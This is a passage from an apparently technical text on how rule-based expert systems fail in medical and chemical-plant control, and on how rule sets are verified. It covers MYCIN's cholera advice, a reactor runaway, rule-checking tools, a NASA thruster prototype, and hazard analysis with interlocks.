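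A bad reading can also prevent a rule from firing. Another ICI newsletter in the IChemE collection describes an operator starting up a reactor who planned to turn on the cooling water when the temperature rose. The recorder in front of him was faulty and did not show the rise, so he left the water off and the reaction ran away. A second recorder, lower on the panel, showed the rise, and its alarm alerted him before the runaway became serious. A rule connected only to the first recorder would also have left the water off.

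Finally, the system may have no variable for the fact that should decide the case:

- IF the organism is the cholera bacterium, THEN recommend tetracycline for two weeks.
- Impossible to write without a new variable: IF the patient is losing fluid rapidly, THEN replace the fluid first.

Someone has to add the missing variable and find a way to measure it or ask about it. Reordering or rewording the existing rules cannot fix the problem. The cholera rule simplifies what MYCIN did in McCarthy's best-known example.

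### MYCIN and cholera

MYCIN advised doctors on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, noted that if a user tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommends two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy wrote that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but that the patient would probably die long before the two weeks were over. Cholera causes such severe diarrhea that the loss of fluid can kill within hours, so the urgent treatment is to replace water and salts.

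The omission came from MYCIN's ontology, the set of things its variables could stand for. McCarthy listed these as bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, with illness and death absent. MYCIN collected many facts about a patient, but used them only to choose drugs for the infection. It therefore could not compare two weeks of treatment with the time the patient had left to live.

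MYCIN also did not predict what would happen after treatment began. In another part of the lecture, *Common Sense Knowledge*, McCarthy points out that the program could not answer questions such as "What bad things might happen if I give this patient penicillin?" The doctors who supplied its knowledge had thought about the effects of each treatment, but the rules contained only the treatments they chose. A rule that recommends two weeks of tetracycline depends on someone keeping the patient alive that long. The doctors could leave this unsaid, just as the staff in Leeds could leave unsaid that they checked the breathing tube before increasing the oxygen.

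Cholera patients also keep losing fluid while the antibiotic kills the bacteria. McCarthy considered the representation of such simultaneous events a major unsolved problem. Researchers have since developed formal languages for it, so this part of his criticism applies more to the systems of his time than to every possible rule base. The rules in VM could already follow some changes over time. Even with a better language, a system would still need facts about fluid loss.

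MYCIN's way of collecting facts made the problem worse. The program asked the questions, and the user answered with single words or standard phrases. A doctor worried about the patient's fluids could not type a sentence about them and expect the program to use it.

A builder could easily add advice telling the doctor to replace fluids in cholera. This would fix the example but would not cover other infections that need urgent treatment besides an antibiotic. A closed-loop system that ran the patient's drip would also need to know how much fluid the patient had lost and how fast.

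McCarthy conceded that MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense as long as its user had common sense and understood its limits. In his example, a doctor would presumably know that the diarrhea needed treatment and look elsewhere for how to treat it. He also suspected that the worry that MYCIN would mislead doctors came partly from programmers underestimating their users. The consultation he described was hypothetical, and doctors never used MYCIN in routine care.

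After the lecture, an audience member proposed that a patient is safe only if at least two of the program, the physician and the patient have common sense. McCarthy replied that the physician was supposed to supply it, and that it was unclear whether MYCIN needed it too. If the same rules controlled an infusion pump, no physician would read the recommendation before the drug reached the patient. McCarthy's reply therefore supports using the rules to advise a competent doctor much more than using them for closed-loop control.

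### The reactor that held its valves

A doctor could ignore MYCIN's advice, but Kletz's 1981 newsletter describes an incident at another company in which a similar oversight directly affected a chemical reactor. The control program was ordinary software and, as far as Kletz's account shows, contained no rules obtained from experts. But the instruction that caused the trouble was an if-then rule that an expert system could easily have contained: IF a fault occurs anywhere on the plant, THEN leave all controlled variables as they are and sound an alarm.

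Leveson and Stephanopoulos (2014), in *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety*, retell the incident and place it in England. The computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a reflux condenser, which removes the heat of the reaction by turning vapor from the reactor back into liquid.

One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. Following the rule, it sounded the alarm and held the water at its low flow. The operators investigated and found that the oil level was normal, but by then the reactor had overheated. Its relief valve lifted and discharged the contents into the atmosphere.

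Leveson and Stephanopoulos conclude that no component failed, because every part worked as specified and only the combination was hazardous. This is slightly too strong, since Kletz reports that the oil signal was false. But their broader argument, that making each part more reliable does not make the whole plant safe, still holds. A more reliable oil sensor would have prevented this accident, but the reactor would have remained exposed to any real fault just after the catalyst was added, because a true signal would have stopped the increase in cooling just as the false one did.

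In terms of the six failures, the general rule needed an exception for the period after the catalyst went in. A false reading then triggered the rule, and the damage occurred because the last setting stayed in place. Kletz blamed blanket instructions, whether to people or to computers, and wanted engineers to consider each fault separately in each phase of operation. On a plant with 40 fault signals and 6 phases, they would have to consider 240 combinations, even if only one fault occurs at a time.

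The exception is also harder to write than it looks. *Lessons from Texas City*, a trade article in Control Global, describes the missing requirement as a flow of water into the condenser whenever catalyst is added. Taken literally, this would not have prevented the accident, because some water was already flowing. The rule needed to require enough water to remove the heat, and that amount depends on how much material is reacting.

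### How quickly a held valve becomes dangerous

Kletz gave no temperatures or quantities, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose the reactor holds 2,000 kg of material, and each kilogram takes 4.2 kJ to warm by 1°C. Warming the whole batch by 1°C takes 2,000 × 4.2 = 8,400 kJ.

After the catalyst goes in, the reaction releases 200 kW of heat, and the held valve lets through enough water to remove 50 kW. The remaining 150 kW adds 9,000 kJ every minute. Warming the batch by 1 K takes 8,400 kJ, so the temperature rises by about 1.07 K per minute. If the batch starts at 60 °C and becomes dangerous at 100 °C, the operators have 40 ÷ 1.07, or about 37 minutes.

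The real margin could be much smaller, because reactions usually speed up as they get hotter. If the rate doubles with every 10 K, a common rule of thumb, the batch would reach 100 °C in about 11 minutes from the same starting values. A hotter batch would also lose somewhat more heat to the condenser and gradually use up its ingredients, which would add some time. Still, a team that takes 15 minutes to check a gearbox may be too late, even if it would have been in time under the first calculation.

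The same rule can be harmless at other points in the batch:

| When the fault signal arrives | Heat released | Heat removed at the held setting | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the catalyst goes in | 0 kW | 50 kW | Falls by 0.36 K per minute |
| Just after the catalyst goes in | 200 kW | 50 kW | Rises by 1.07 K per minute |
| After the cooling has caught up | 200 kW | 200 kW | Stays the same |
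| Near the end of the reaction | 20 kW | 200 kW | Falls by 1.29 K per minute |

Late in a batch, there is also less material left to react. The European Commission's Major Accident Hazards Bureau (MAHB) explains that the temperature rise after a cooling failure is proportional to the amount of unreacted material. If a fresh batch could heat itself by 100 K when all cooling stopped, a batch with a tenth of its material left to react could heat itself by only 10 K, say from 60 to 70 °C. The fresh batch could get hot enough to start a second reaction, in which the material decomposes and releases more heat.

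Holding the valve therefore only sometimes leaves the plant in a safe state, meaning a condition it can stay in without causing harm. Even the falling temperatures in the table can cause harm, because a cold reaction slows down and leaves unreacted material that can react later if the batch warms up.

A rule like this can build up a good record before it fails. Suppose a batch takes eight hours, the dangerous period lasts 20 minutes, and faults are equally likely at any time. Each fault then has about a 4% chance of falling in the dangerous period, and there is about a 65% chance that the first ten will all miss it. After ten alarms with no harm, staff would have good reason to think the rule worked, though all ten faults had happened to occur when holding the valves was safe.

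### Why the system gives no warning

A brittle system performs well inside its intended scope and fails abruptly outside it, without giving any signal. McCarthy called expert systems brittle because they are difficult to extend beyond their original scope and usually don't recognize their own limitations. A textbook glossary entry, *brittleness*, also applies the term to learned models, because their training data may cover only a limited range of cases.

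The engine does not signal that a case is unforeseen, because it matches rules to facts in the same way for a typical patient and for one the rule writers never imagined. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observe that systems like MYCIN often do not specify the limits of their knowledge. If those limits are not in the rule base, the engine cannot check whether a case falls outside them.

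MYCIN did warn users when they entered a bacterium missing from its vocabulary, by replying "unrecognized response". The cholera bacterium was in the vocabulary, so it did not trigger this warning. MYCIN lacked knowledge about the patient's fluids, and it had no check for that gap.

Builders can add useful rules that test whether a case is in scope. A weaning system, for instance, could reject patients below a certain age or readings outside a certain range. But builders can only write tests for boundaries they have thought of, and the system needs a reading that shows when a patient has crossed one. For example, a patient whose heart began to fail would be outside NéoGanesh's scope, but all three of the system's inputs could still be within their usual ranges.

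The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* explain that a controller chooses its actions from a model of the process, and that accidents often occur when the model is wrong. In the reactor, the rule did not distinguish between phases of the batch. The computer had just added the catalyst, so its own outputs could have shown which phase the batch was in, but the rule did not use them.

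The explanations that make expert systems attractive do not solve this problem. A list of the rules that fired could show a doctor why MYCIN chose tetracycline, but it would not mention the fluids that no rule considered. Software for thruster valves has even reported faults as normal. An engineer who reads the log of a closed-loop system after an accident may find very little that looks unusual:

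| Failure | What the log would typically contain |
|---|---|
| No rule fires | No new action, as in a quiet period |
| A default applies | The same entry as when the default is correct |
| An exception is missing | An ordinary rule, correctly matched |
| Two sound rules combine badly | Two ordinary rules that keep firing in turn |
| A reading is faulty | An ordinary rule and a believable value |
| The deciding fact has no variable | An ordinary rule, with no trace of the missing fact |

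Two rules firing repeatedly is the easiest of these to spot because the settings drift in a visible pattern. A missing variable is the hardest, and the investigator usually has to learn about it from the patient, the plant or a witness.

### What certainty scores measure

Some systems attach a score to each conclusion, and users can easily take a high score as a sign that the case is within scope. MYCIN's developers called its scores certainty factors, which ran from −1 for a definitely false conclusion to 1 for a definitely true one. McCarthy described them as measures of uncertainty, not probabilities.

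Each rule had a strength based on an expert's judgment. To score a conclusion, the program multiplied this strength by the score of the rule's lowest-scoring condition. Suppose a rule has a strength of 0.7 and two conditions with scores of 1.0 and 0.8. Its conclusion then scores 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If a second rule supports the same conclusion with a score of 0.6, the program closes 60% of the remaining distance to 1, giving 0.56 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.82.

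The result shows how strongly the rules support the conclusion, given the facts the user entered. It helps users compare two possible organisms, and a low score indicates weak evidence. But 0.82 does not mean the conclusion is right in 82% of cases, because the number depends partly on the strengths experts chose for the rules, and two rules that rely on closely related symptoms can count much of the same evidence twice.

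A developer could check the scores against past cases. If conclusions scored above 0.8 had been correct in 950 of 1,000 cases, a user could learn much more from the scores about similar patients, but still little about a kind of patient not among the thousand.

A low score can reveal an unforeseen case, because an unusual patient may match only a few rules and match them weakly. A high score is much weaker evidence that a case is ordinary. If a system could act automatically only when its score was above 0.8, it would not treat a patient whose test results were unclear. But a laboratory can identify cholera bacteria with near certainty, so the recommendation of tetracycline alone could easily pass the threshold.

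## Checking a rule set for gaps, conflicts and dependence on order

Some dangerous faults are visible in the rules before anyone connects the system to a patient or plant. The vent valve rules in the previous section gave no action above 8 bar, and a program can find that gap by comparing the limits in the rules with the range of the pressure sensor. This comparison is part of verification, which checks that a system meets its specification. Because the program doesn't need a live system, it can check combinations of readings that a hospital might not see for years. How much risk this removes depends on what the program compares the rules with.

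### A decision table for a small rule base

A decision table lists every combination of conditions and the action that the rules give for each one. Suppose a weaning system classes a patient's breathing as slow, normal or fast, and exhaled carbon dioxide as low, normal or high. It has five treatment rules, invented for this example:

- Rule A: IF breathing is fast, THEN raise the pressure support.
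- Rule B: IF breathing is fast AND carbon dioxide is low, THEN leave the support unchanged.
- Rule C: IF breathing is fast AND carbon dioxide is high, THEN raise the pressure support.
- Rule D: IF breathing is normal AND carbon dioxide is normal, THEN lower the pressure support.
- Rule E: IF breathing is slow AND carbon dioxide is low or normal, THEN lower the pressure support.

| Breathing | Low carbon dioxide | Normal carbon dioxide | High carbon dioxide |
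|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Lower (E) | Lower (E) | No rule |
| Normal | No rule | Lower (D) | No rule |
| Fast | Raise (A) or no change (B) | Raise (A) | Raise (A and C) |

Three of the nine combinations have no rule. The most urgent gap is slow breathing with high carbon dioxide, because this patient is not breathing enough and the system would leave the support unchanged.

Rules A and B conflict when breathing is fast and carbon dioxide is low. The builder may have intended Rule B as an exception to Rule A. If so, the engine has to give Rule B priority, and the table does not show whether it does. Rule C is redundant because Rule A already gives the same action. This does no harm now, but if an engineer later changes Rule A and overlooks Rule C, the two rules will conflict.

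Circular and unreachable rules do not show up in this table, because they depend on how rules supply facts to one another. Suppose the team adds three more:

- Rule F: IF the patient is stable, THEN the patient is ready for a breathing trial.
- Rule G: IF the patient is ready for a breathing trial, THEN the patient is stable.
- Rule H: IF the patient is sedated, THEN leave the support unchanged.

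To check these, a reviewer lists where each fact can come from. Rules F and G form a circle, since each supplies the other's condition and nothing else supplies either. A forward-chaining engine would never fire them, and a backward-chaining engine could go around them endlessly unless its programmers had made it check for loops. Rule H is unreachable if no sensor, user entry or other rule can establish that a patient is sedated. A reviewer who sees Rule H in the listing could easily assume that the system treats sedated patients differently, when it treats them like everyone else.

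### The ONCOCIN checker and its successors

ONCOCIN was a Stanford program that advised doctors on cancer treatment. In *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe describe a second program that found common errors in ONCOCIN's rules while the team was still developing them.

Rushby (1988) describes the procedure in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a review for NASA. The checker first grouped the rules by the quantity their conclusions set, so all the rules for one drug's dose, for example, would be in one group. For each group, it listed the variables used in the rules' conditions and built a table of every combination of their values. It then searched the table for conflicts and redundant rules, and flagged each combination without a rule as a possible missing rule.

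The checker treated every combination as needing a rule, which is cautious but produces false alarms when a combination cannot occur. An expert still has to decide which of the proposed rules the system needs and what those rules should do.

A later program, CHECK, worked with an expert system shell from the aerospace company Lockheed. According to *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness*, it also searched for circular rules, unreachable clauses and dead ends. Rushby adds that it could find a condition that tests for a value outside the permitted set. For example, a rule that tests for "hi" will never fire if the sensor reports "high".

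These programs mostly looked for inconsistency between two rules at a time. Rushby gives a set of rules, in symbols, that passes such checks but still contradicts itself. A version for a chemical reactor might read:

- IF the temperature or the pressure is high, THEN the reactor is overheating.
- IF the pressure or the liquid level is high, THEN the reactor is too full.
- IF the reactor is overheating, THEN open the water inlet.
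- IF the reactor is too full, THEN close the water inlet.

High pressure alone fires all four of these rules, and the last two give opposite instructions for the same valve. A program that looks for identical conditions with opposite conclusions misses this conflict because no two of the rules have the same conditions.

Rushby describes a more thorough method, which he credits to Bellman and Walter. For each conclusion, the program collects all the conditions that can lead to it. It then checks whether any situation satisfies the conditions for two incompatible conclusions, which is a conflict, or for no conclusion, which is a gap. In one of their examples, some rules applied to values above 6 and others to values below 6, but none applied to exactly 6. Rushby gave the conditions to a theorem prover, a program that searches for mathematical proofs, and it failed to prove that the rules covered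 every case. After he changed "below 6" to "6 or below", it completed the proof in a couple of seconds.

Passing such checks is weaker evidence than it may seem. Rushby cites Pearce's comparison of two systems for diagnosing faults in a satellite's power supply. Engineers wrote the first system's 110 rules by hand. A checking program found seven problems in them, and the system correctly diagnosed 10 of 14 simulated failures. A program generated the second system's 75 rules from a model of how the power supply worked. The checker gave no warnings about these rules, and the system correctly diagnosed all 14 failures.

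Rushby concluded that checkers address the symptoms of unreliable rules but not the causes. He asked how many deeper problems remain if such crude tools can find some. The comparison is small, and he does not say whether the seven problems caused the four wrong diagnoses, but it suggests that generating rules from a good model of the equipment can prevent some errors. Builders of ventilator systems have less chance to do this because good models of patients are so hard to define.

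### How many combinations a rule base covers

A table with nine combinations fits on a page, but the number of combinations grows quickly as variables are added. Ten variables with three levels each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. A rule that fixes six of the variables leaves the other four free, so it matches 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Two hundred such rules cover at most 200 × 81 = 16,200 combinations, or 27%, and fewer if any rules overlap. Covering every combination would take at least 729 such rules.

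Many of the other 42,849 combinations may be impossible or need no action, but someone has to check. A specialist who spent one minute on each would need about 714 hours.

Rules with fewer conditions match more combinations. A rule that fixes only two variables matches 6,561 combinations, and a default matches all 59,049. A builder can therefore remove every gap by adding "OTHERWISE, leave the settings unchanged", without learning anything about patients. The reactor that held its valves had a similarly broad rule. It applied to every fault on the plant, so a search for fault signals without a rule would have found no gap. Broad rules reduce the risk of gaps but increase the risk of missing exceptions, which are harder to detect automatically.

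The count also includes only the variables the builders chose. ONCOCIN's checker took its variables from the conditions of existing rules, so a variable that no rule mentioned could not appear in its tables. The same check on MYCIN would have produced no row for a cholera patient losing fluid.

Adding the missing variable to the table does not reveal the fault on its own. Suppose a builder adds chronic lung disease as an eleventh variable, with the levels none, mild and severe. The table grows to 177,147 combinations, but the old rules don't include lung disease, so each one matches at all three levels and coverage stays at 27%. A rule set with full coverage would likewise keep it. The checker reports no new gap because neither the table nor the rules specify that severe lung disease calls for a different oxygen target. A person has to supply that fact, and experts often leave out what seems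 obvious to them.

TEIRESIAS, a program that helped people extend MYCIN's rule base, could sometimes prompt for a missing condition. It compared each new rule with patterns it found in the existing rules. If every other rule about the same two factors also mentioned the patient's age, it prompted the author to consider adding a condition about age. This could catch a forgotten condition only if other authors had included it in their rules.

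### Model checking and proof

A decision table shows which rules match a set of readings, but not what happens when one rule's conclusion triggers another rule. Model checking follows these sequences of rules. An engineer describes the system's possible states and the steps between them, then writes down a property that should hold. The model checker explores every state the system can reach. If the property fails, the checker can return a counterexample, which is the sequence of steps that led to the failure.

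Pira, Zand Miralvand and Soltani (2014), in *Verification of Confliction and Unreachability in Rule-Based Expert Systems with Model Checking*, applied model checking to five rules about five statements, each of which could be true, false or unknown. They started with one statement true and the others unknown, then used the model checker UPPAAL to test whether certain rules could become active. The test showed that two rules with opposite conclusions could both become active. It also showed that a third rule never could, because it required a statement to be false and nothing could make that statement false.

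In a safety-critical system, deleting an unreachable rule would often be the wrong repair, although Pira and colleagues say that such a rule must be removed. Rule H was unreachable because the system had no input for sedation, and deleting it would leave sedated patients without the protection its author intended. It is better to add the missing input or exclude these patients from the system.

The main difficulty with model checking is state explosion, in which the number of states grows so fast that the checker runs out of memory. It then returns no result, which a hurried team could mistake for a pass. Pira and colleagues claim to have overcome the problem. They count (3 + m)² states for m rules, which gives 64 for their example and 41,209 for 200 rules.

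However, that count covers only the positions in their diagram, not the values of the statements. Five statements with three possible values each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so the model could have up to 64 × 243 = 15,552 states, not counting its record of which rules have fired. Many of these states are unreachable, and modern checkers avoid storing each one separately. But 40 such statements have about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ combinations, and drawing a diagram of the rules does not reduce that number.

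An engineer can sometimes avoid the explosion by proving a narrower property. Rushby's example is a toy expert system that packs groceries. A bag breaks at 30 pounds, and counts as full when it holds 6 large items, 12 medium ones or 24 small ones. Large items weigh up to 4 pounds, and medium and small ones up to 2. Testing every possible order of up to 100 items would take about 8 × 10⁷⁷ tests. Rushby instead assumed that a bag was safe and asked whether any single rule could make it unsafe:

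- The rule for large items adds them only to bags that hold fewer than six large items and nothing else, so a bag can reach at most 6 × 4 = 24 pounds.
- The rule for medium items works the same way and allows at most 12 × 2 = 24 pounds.
- The rule for small items adds them to any bag that is not full. A bag with 14 small items can already weigh 28 pounds, so one more can bring it to 30 and break it.

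An empty bag is safe. If each of the three rules had kept a safe bag safe, no sequence of them could have made a bag unsafe, and the proof would have covered every order of items. The proof failed, but attempting it showed which rule was at fault.

The same reasoning could show that no sequence of rules raises a ventilator's pressure above a fixed maximum. Rushby recommends formal proof mainly for limits of this kind, because it is often impossible to write down what a correct decision would be in every case. The proof still depends on its assumptions. If the shop starts to sell a 7-pound item, a bag of six could weigh 42 pounds. Also, a ventilator pressure below the maximum may still be wrong for a particular patient.

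The proof tool must also interpret rules as the engine does. In ordinary logic, a set of statements is consistent if at least one situation makes them all true. Rules A and B are consistent in this sense because both are true of any patient who is not breathing fast, but they give different instructions for a patient who breathes fast and has low carbon dioxide. Rushby takes a similar pair from the researcher Ginsberg and warns that checkers often lack a precise definition of the consistency they test for.

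### Guidelines and generated rules

Published medical guidelines can contain the same faults as rule bases, because their authors write for doctors who can interpret an unclear sentence. In *Improving Medical Protocols by Formal Methods*, ten Teije, Marcos and colleagues (2006) rewrote two published protocols in a formal language, one for jaundice in newborns and one for type 2 diabetes. They then used a theorem prover to check whether the protocols had certain desirable properties. They found errors, including ambiguous and incomplete instructions. Some problems of this kind appear during translation, before any proof begins, because the translator has to choose one meaning. But a guideline can be consistent and still recommend the wrong treatment for a patient its authors did not consider.

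Language models now write some rules, which increases the need for automatic checks. *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano, 2026) proposes a system that turns plain-language goals into formal rules and then verifies them in three stages. The first checks the rule's form and vocabulary, the second checks for contradictions with existing rules, and the third checks that the rule preserves required safety properties. The results published in April 2026 cover only rule generation, not verification, and the paper lists automated detection of conflicts with existing rules as future work.

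The generation results come from a small, older model, GPT-4o mini, and two driving tasks. For merging into heavy traffic, the model proposed eight conditions and combined them into four. For keeping a constant speed on a highway, it reduced eight conditions to six. It then classified which conditions were necessary and which sets of them were sufficient.

Some of the model's judgments contradict each other. In the merging task, it classed only two of the four conditions as necessary on their own. In a later step, it listed each of the four as a necessary set with one member, which means that all four are necessary on their own. Because a set with one member contains no combination, the difference does not support Rehan and colleagues' interpretation that some conditions matter only in combination.

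The highway task has a more dangerous result. The model classified two sets of conditions as sufficient for keeping a constant speed, but one of them does not require the road to be free of obstacles. A car that acted on this set could approach a stopped truck without slowing down.

A flawed formal rule can also look correct. To express "sufficient distance from other vehicles to merge safely", the model wrote that if traffic is not dense, the distances in front and behind are safe. This is false, since a driver can follow too closely on an almost empty road. The rule also does not apply to the task, which was to merge into heavy traffic. A check of the rule's form would miss these errors, and a check for contradictions could catch them only if another rule covered the same point. Newer models would probably avoid some of these errors, but the results provide no evidence that the proposed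 verification would catch the rest.

### NASA's thruster pack prototype

Static checks and tests both found faults in a NASA prototype, and the most serious fault depended on something outside the rules. The Manned Maneuvering Unit was a backpack with 24 gas thrusters that an astronaut used to move around in space. It had two sets of control electronics, side A and side B. If one failed, the pilot had to find the faulty side and switch to a backup mode, in which one side controlled the thrusters alone. McDonnell Douglas built a prototype to automate this task in CLIPS, a programming language for rule-based systems. Rushby and Crow (1990) examined the prototype for NASA in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*.

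The program compared each of the pilot's commands with the thrusters the electronics switched on. If the wrong thrusters came on, it treated that side of the electronics as possibly faulty, tested both sides in backup mode and chose one to use. Of its 104 rules, 73 encoded the correct thrusters for each command, 14 handled recovery, 7 tested the tanks and thrusters, and 10 printed messages or supported the demonstration.

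Rushby and Crow searched the rules with a checking tool and a text editor, and read them closely. They found four facts that the program recorded but never used. Four rules for the gyroscope required the automatic attitude control to be off, while all similar rules required it to be on. One rule recorded the fact "checking thruster", but other rules tested for "checking thrusters". Compilers for many ordinary languages would have rejected the misspelled name, but CLIPS accepted it as a new fact.

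A deeper problem was that the program relied on its rules firing in a particular order. When it suspected side A, two rules could match at once. One tested side A in backup mode and reported a fault if the wrong thrusters were on. The other moved on as if side A had passed. The program worked only if the test came first, which it did because the test rules were earlier in the file and this version of CLIPS favored earlier rules. The CLIPS documentation stated that the order in such cases was not guaranteed.

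To confirm this, Rushby and Crow put the recovery rules before the test rules and simulated a side A that was faulty in both modes. The program marked side A as suspect, never tested it, and declared it good. The rules were worded as before, and a new version of CLIPS could have had the same effect without anyone editing the file.

They then tested the program on eleven classes of input, chosen so that the program should treat all the inputs in a class alike. They ran every case in seven of the classes, which came to thousands of tests, and a few cases in each of the other four. The program failed in four classes:

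| Input | What the program did |
|---|---|
| No command | Entered an endless loop, so it could not detect a thruster that was on by mistake |
| More than one command at once | Reported normal operation whatever the thrusters did |
| Side A suspected but working in backup mode, side B faulty | Wrongly reported a "coupled" failure before testing side B, then recovered |
| Side B suspected but working in backup mode, side A faulty | Wrongly reported a "coupled" failure before testing side A, then recovered |

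The false report of normal operation is the most worrying. In one run, the input combined a rotation with a movement in a straight line, and side A switched on only one of the two thrusters it should have. The program fired five rules and reported that both sides were on. It had no rules for combined commands, and when no fault rule matched, it concluded that the electronics worked. The designers had assumed that only one command would arrive at a time, but no rule checked this. Rushby and Crow call this input nonsense because it also had the automatic attitude control on and the gyroscope off, though they note that a malfunction can produce such input. The real unit did accept combined commands, however, so a pilot could have sent a rotation and a straight-line movement together in ordinary use.

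The procedure that the rules carried out also had a weakness. After a failure, the program tested the suspected side in backup mode before testing the other side. Rushby and Crow believed a side that had failed once would almost certainly fail in backup mode too, so the test could fire the wrong thrusters and put the pilot at risk. They thought it safer to switch to the other side immediately. A consistency check would not find this weakness, because the rules did not conflict.

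Rushby and Crow also rewrote the program in BASIC, a simple conventional language. Their version took about 100 lines, compared with 1,467 lines, excluding comments and blank lines, for the equivalent 97 rules. The BASIC version gave an error message when it received combined commands. They offered it only as a proof of concept and had not verified its behavior for every command, so it is better evidence about clarity than about reliability.

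The study has important limits. McDonnell Douglas had intended the program as a demonstration prototype, and nobody had tested it exhaustively before the study. It modeled a much simpler machine than the real backpack. Rushby and Crow did not consider it AI in any meaningful sense, because it followed a fixed procedure rather than searching for a solution. They called the task singularly ill-suited to CLIPS.

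These caveats make the study a poor guide to how many faults a finished product would have. They matter less for the firing order, since any rule base can depend on it when two rules match at once. A ventilator that must test a sensor before using its reading also follows a procedure, and its builder could make the same mistake.

### Are rules safer because people can read them?

Rushby and Crow could not explain how the thruster program behaved, even after what they describe as an exhaustive study of its rules. They needed experiments to discover that the position of rules in the file mattered. They quote a 1990 paper which claims that programmers can change the rules without worrying about the order of execution, and they call this belief a dangerous delusion. Supporters of rule-based systems often make the broader argument that people can understand the rules without studying the inference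 engine.

Reading is much more useful for judging one rule at a time. A doctor can see that a carbon dioxide limit is too high, and a driver can see that light traffic does not guarantee a safe distance. Comparing similar rules also helps, as with the four gyroscope rules that differed from the rest. Rushby suggests a structured walk-through, in which a subject expert, the person who wrote the rules and a tester examine them in detail with a moderator. The expert can point out a rule that is wrong but consistent with all the others, which no automatic check in this section could do.

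A rule base is harder to understand as a whole than rule by rule. Rushby compares rules to assembly language, the low-level instructions written for a specific machine, because the overall plan is hard to see in both. In ordinary code, a test and its two possible results usually appear together. In the thruster program, a side passed its test when none of the fault rules fired, so no line in the program marked the test as passed. The program also had 72 nearly identical rules for checking commands, which made the important differences between them easy to miss.

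*Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a book chapter by ONCOCIN's researchers, separates checking that the rules are correct from checking that the program interprets and applies them correctly. This division helps in planning the work, but the thruster program could have passed both checks and still failed. The fault was in the combination of rules, since no single rule was visibly wrong and CLIPS was free to run them in either order.

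Whether readability makes rules safer therefore depends on what they are compared with. A reviewer can question the written conditions in a rule base more easily than a learned model, and a doctor who thinks of lung disease can search for a rule that mentions it. The advantage over ordinary code is much less clear, since the BASIC program expressed the same procedure in far fewer lines. Rushby and Crow did not measure how many faults a typical reader would find, and their evidence comes from one program.

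Builders can reduce the dependence on order by writing the required sequence into the conditions, so that the rule that declares side A good cannot match until another rule has recorded a passed test. They can also add a test mode that puts tied rules in random order, as Rushby and Crow recommended to NASA. If a wrong choice between two rules causes a visible failure, each run has a 50% chance of exposing it, and ten runs have only about a one in a thousand chance of missing it. But the runs must include a situation in which both rules match, and testers can only try situations that they have thought of or that a random generator has produced.

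## Limiting what the rules can do: hazard analysis, interlocks and safe states

A rule base can pass every check in the previous section and still leave a cholera patient without fluids, because those checks start from the rules. In hazard analysis, the analyst first lists what could injure the patient or damage the plant, then works back to the commands or omissions that could cause it, and sets limits that apply regardless of the rules' output. For example, a limit on ventilator pressure applies to every patient, including those the rule authors did not foresee.

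### Tracing harm back to commands

A closed-loop weaning system, for example, can raise or lower the pressure support. For each hazard, the analyst asks which of the system's actions or failures to act could cause it. The limits in this table are illustrative, and a hospital's clinicians would set their own.

| Hazard | Harmful command | Harmful omission | Limit on the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient breathes too little | Lowers the support while the patient is tiring | Leaves the support unchanged as breathing weakens | Never below 8 cm H2O without a clinician's approval |
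| Too much pressure injures the lungs | Keeps raising the support | Leaves the support high as the lungs recover | Never above 20 cm H2O |
| The patient stops breathing | Lowers the support under heavy sedation | Starts no backup breaths | Backup breaths within 20 seconds |
| The patient stays on the ventilator too long | Raises the support for an anxious patient | Never tries a lower level | No exact limit |

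A reviewer who only reads the rules can easily miss the omissions, because no rule covers them. The last hazard has no exact limit because the harm builds up over days, and no single hour of high support is clearly wrong.

The people who write the list can miss a harm, but there are far fewer harms than causes. A blocked tube, a failing heart and a collapsed lung can all leave a patient short of oxygen. An analyst who lists "too little oxygen" covers all three, even if nobody thought of the collapsed lung.

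Timing can matter as much as the command itself. Leveson's method of hazard analysis, STPA, therefore also asks whether a command could come too early or too late, or stop too soon. Suppose the reactor from the earlier heating example has a jacket of cooling water around it:

| Error with the cooling valve | When it is dangerous | Result | Limit on the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens too little or too late | Once the catalyst is in | The batch overheats | No catalyst until the water flow is high enough |
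| Opens too far | Before the reaction, or when it is slow | The batch cools and unreacted material builds up | No more ingredients if the temperature falls below a set minimum |
| Closes too soon | While unreacted material remains | The batch heats up again | No reduction in flow while the temperature is rising |

The first limit must specify a flow rate for the cooling water. The reaction releases 200 kW of heat. If the water warms by 10°C in the jacket, each kilogram carries away 42 kJ, so the jacket needs 200 ÷ 42, or about 4.8 kg of water per second. Engineers can enforce this with an interlock, a separate and simpler mechanism that blocks an action unless stated conditions hold. The interlock would keep the catalyst valve shut until a flow meter showed at least 4.8 kg per second. In the reactor incident, the catalyst was already in when the computer froze the valves, so an interlock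 that acted only then would have been too late.

However, this interlock can contribute to the second hazard. Removing 200 kW from a batch that is not yet reacting cools it by about 1.4°C per minute. If the operators wait five minutes before adding the catalyst, the batch is 7°C colder, the reaction starts slowly, and unreacted material builds up. The engineers must therefore also limit the wait.

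A team can then set how often each hazard may occur. Harper's 2000 paper, *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, explains how aviation arrived at its figure. Large aircraft had about one fatal accident per million flying hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. Dividing that tenth among 100 possible failures allows each one a probability of 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour. Harper notes that this assumes a pilot handles the weather and everything else outside the aircraft. A closed-loop system takes over some of those judgments. A ventilator system may misjudge a patient even when none of its parts are broken, so a target that covers only breakdowns would miss the most important hazard here.

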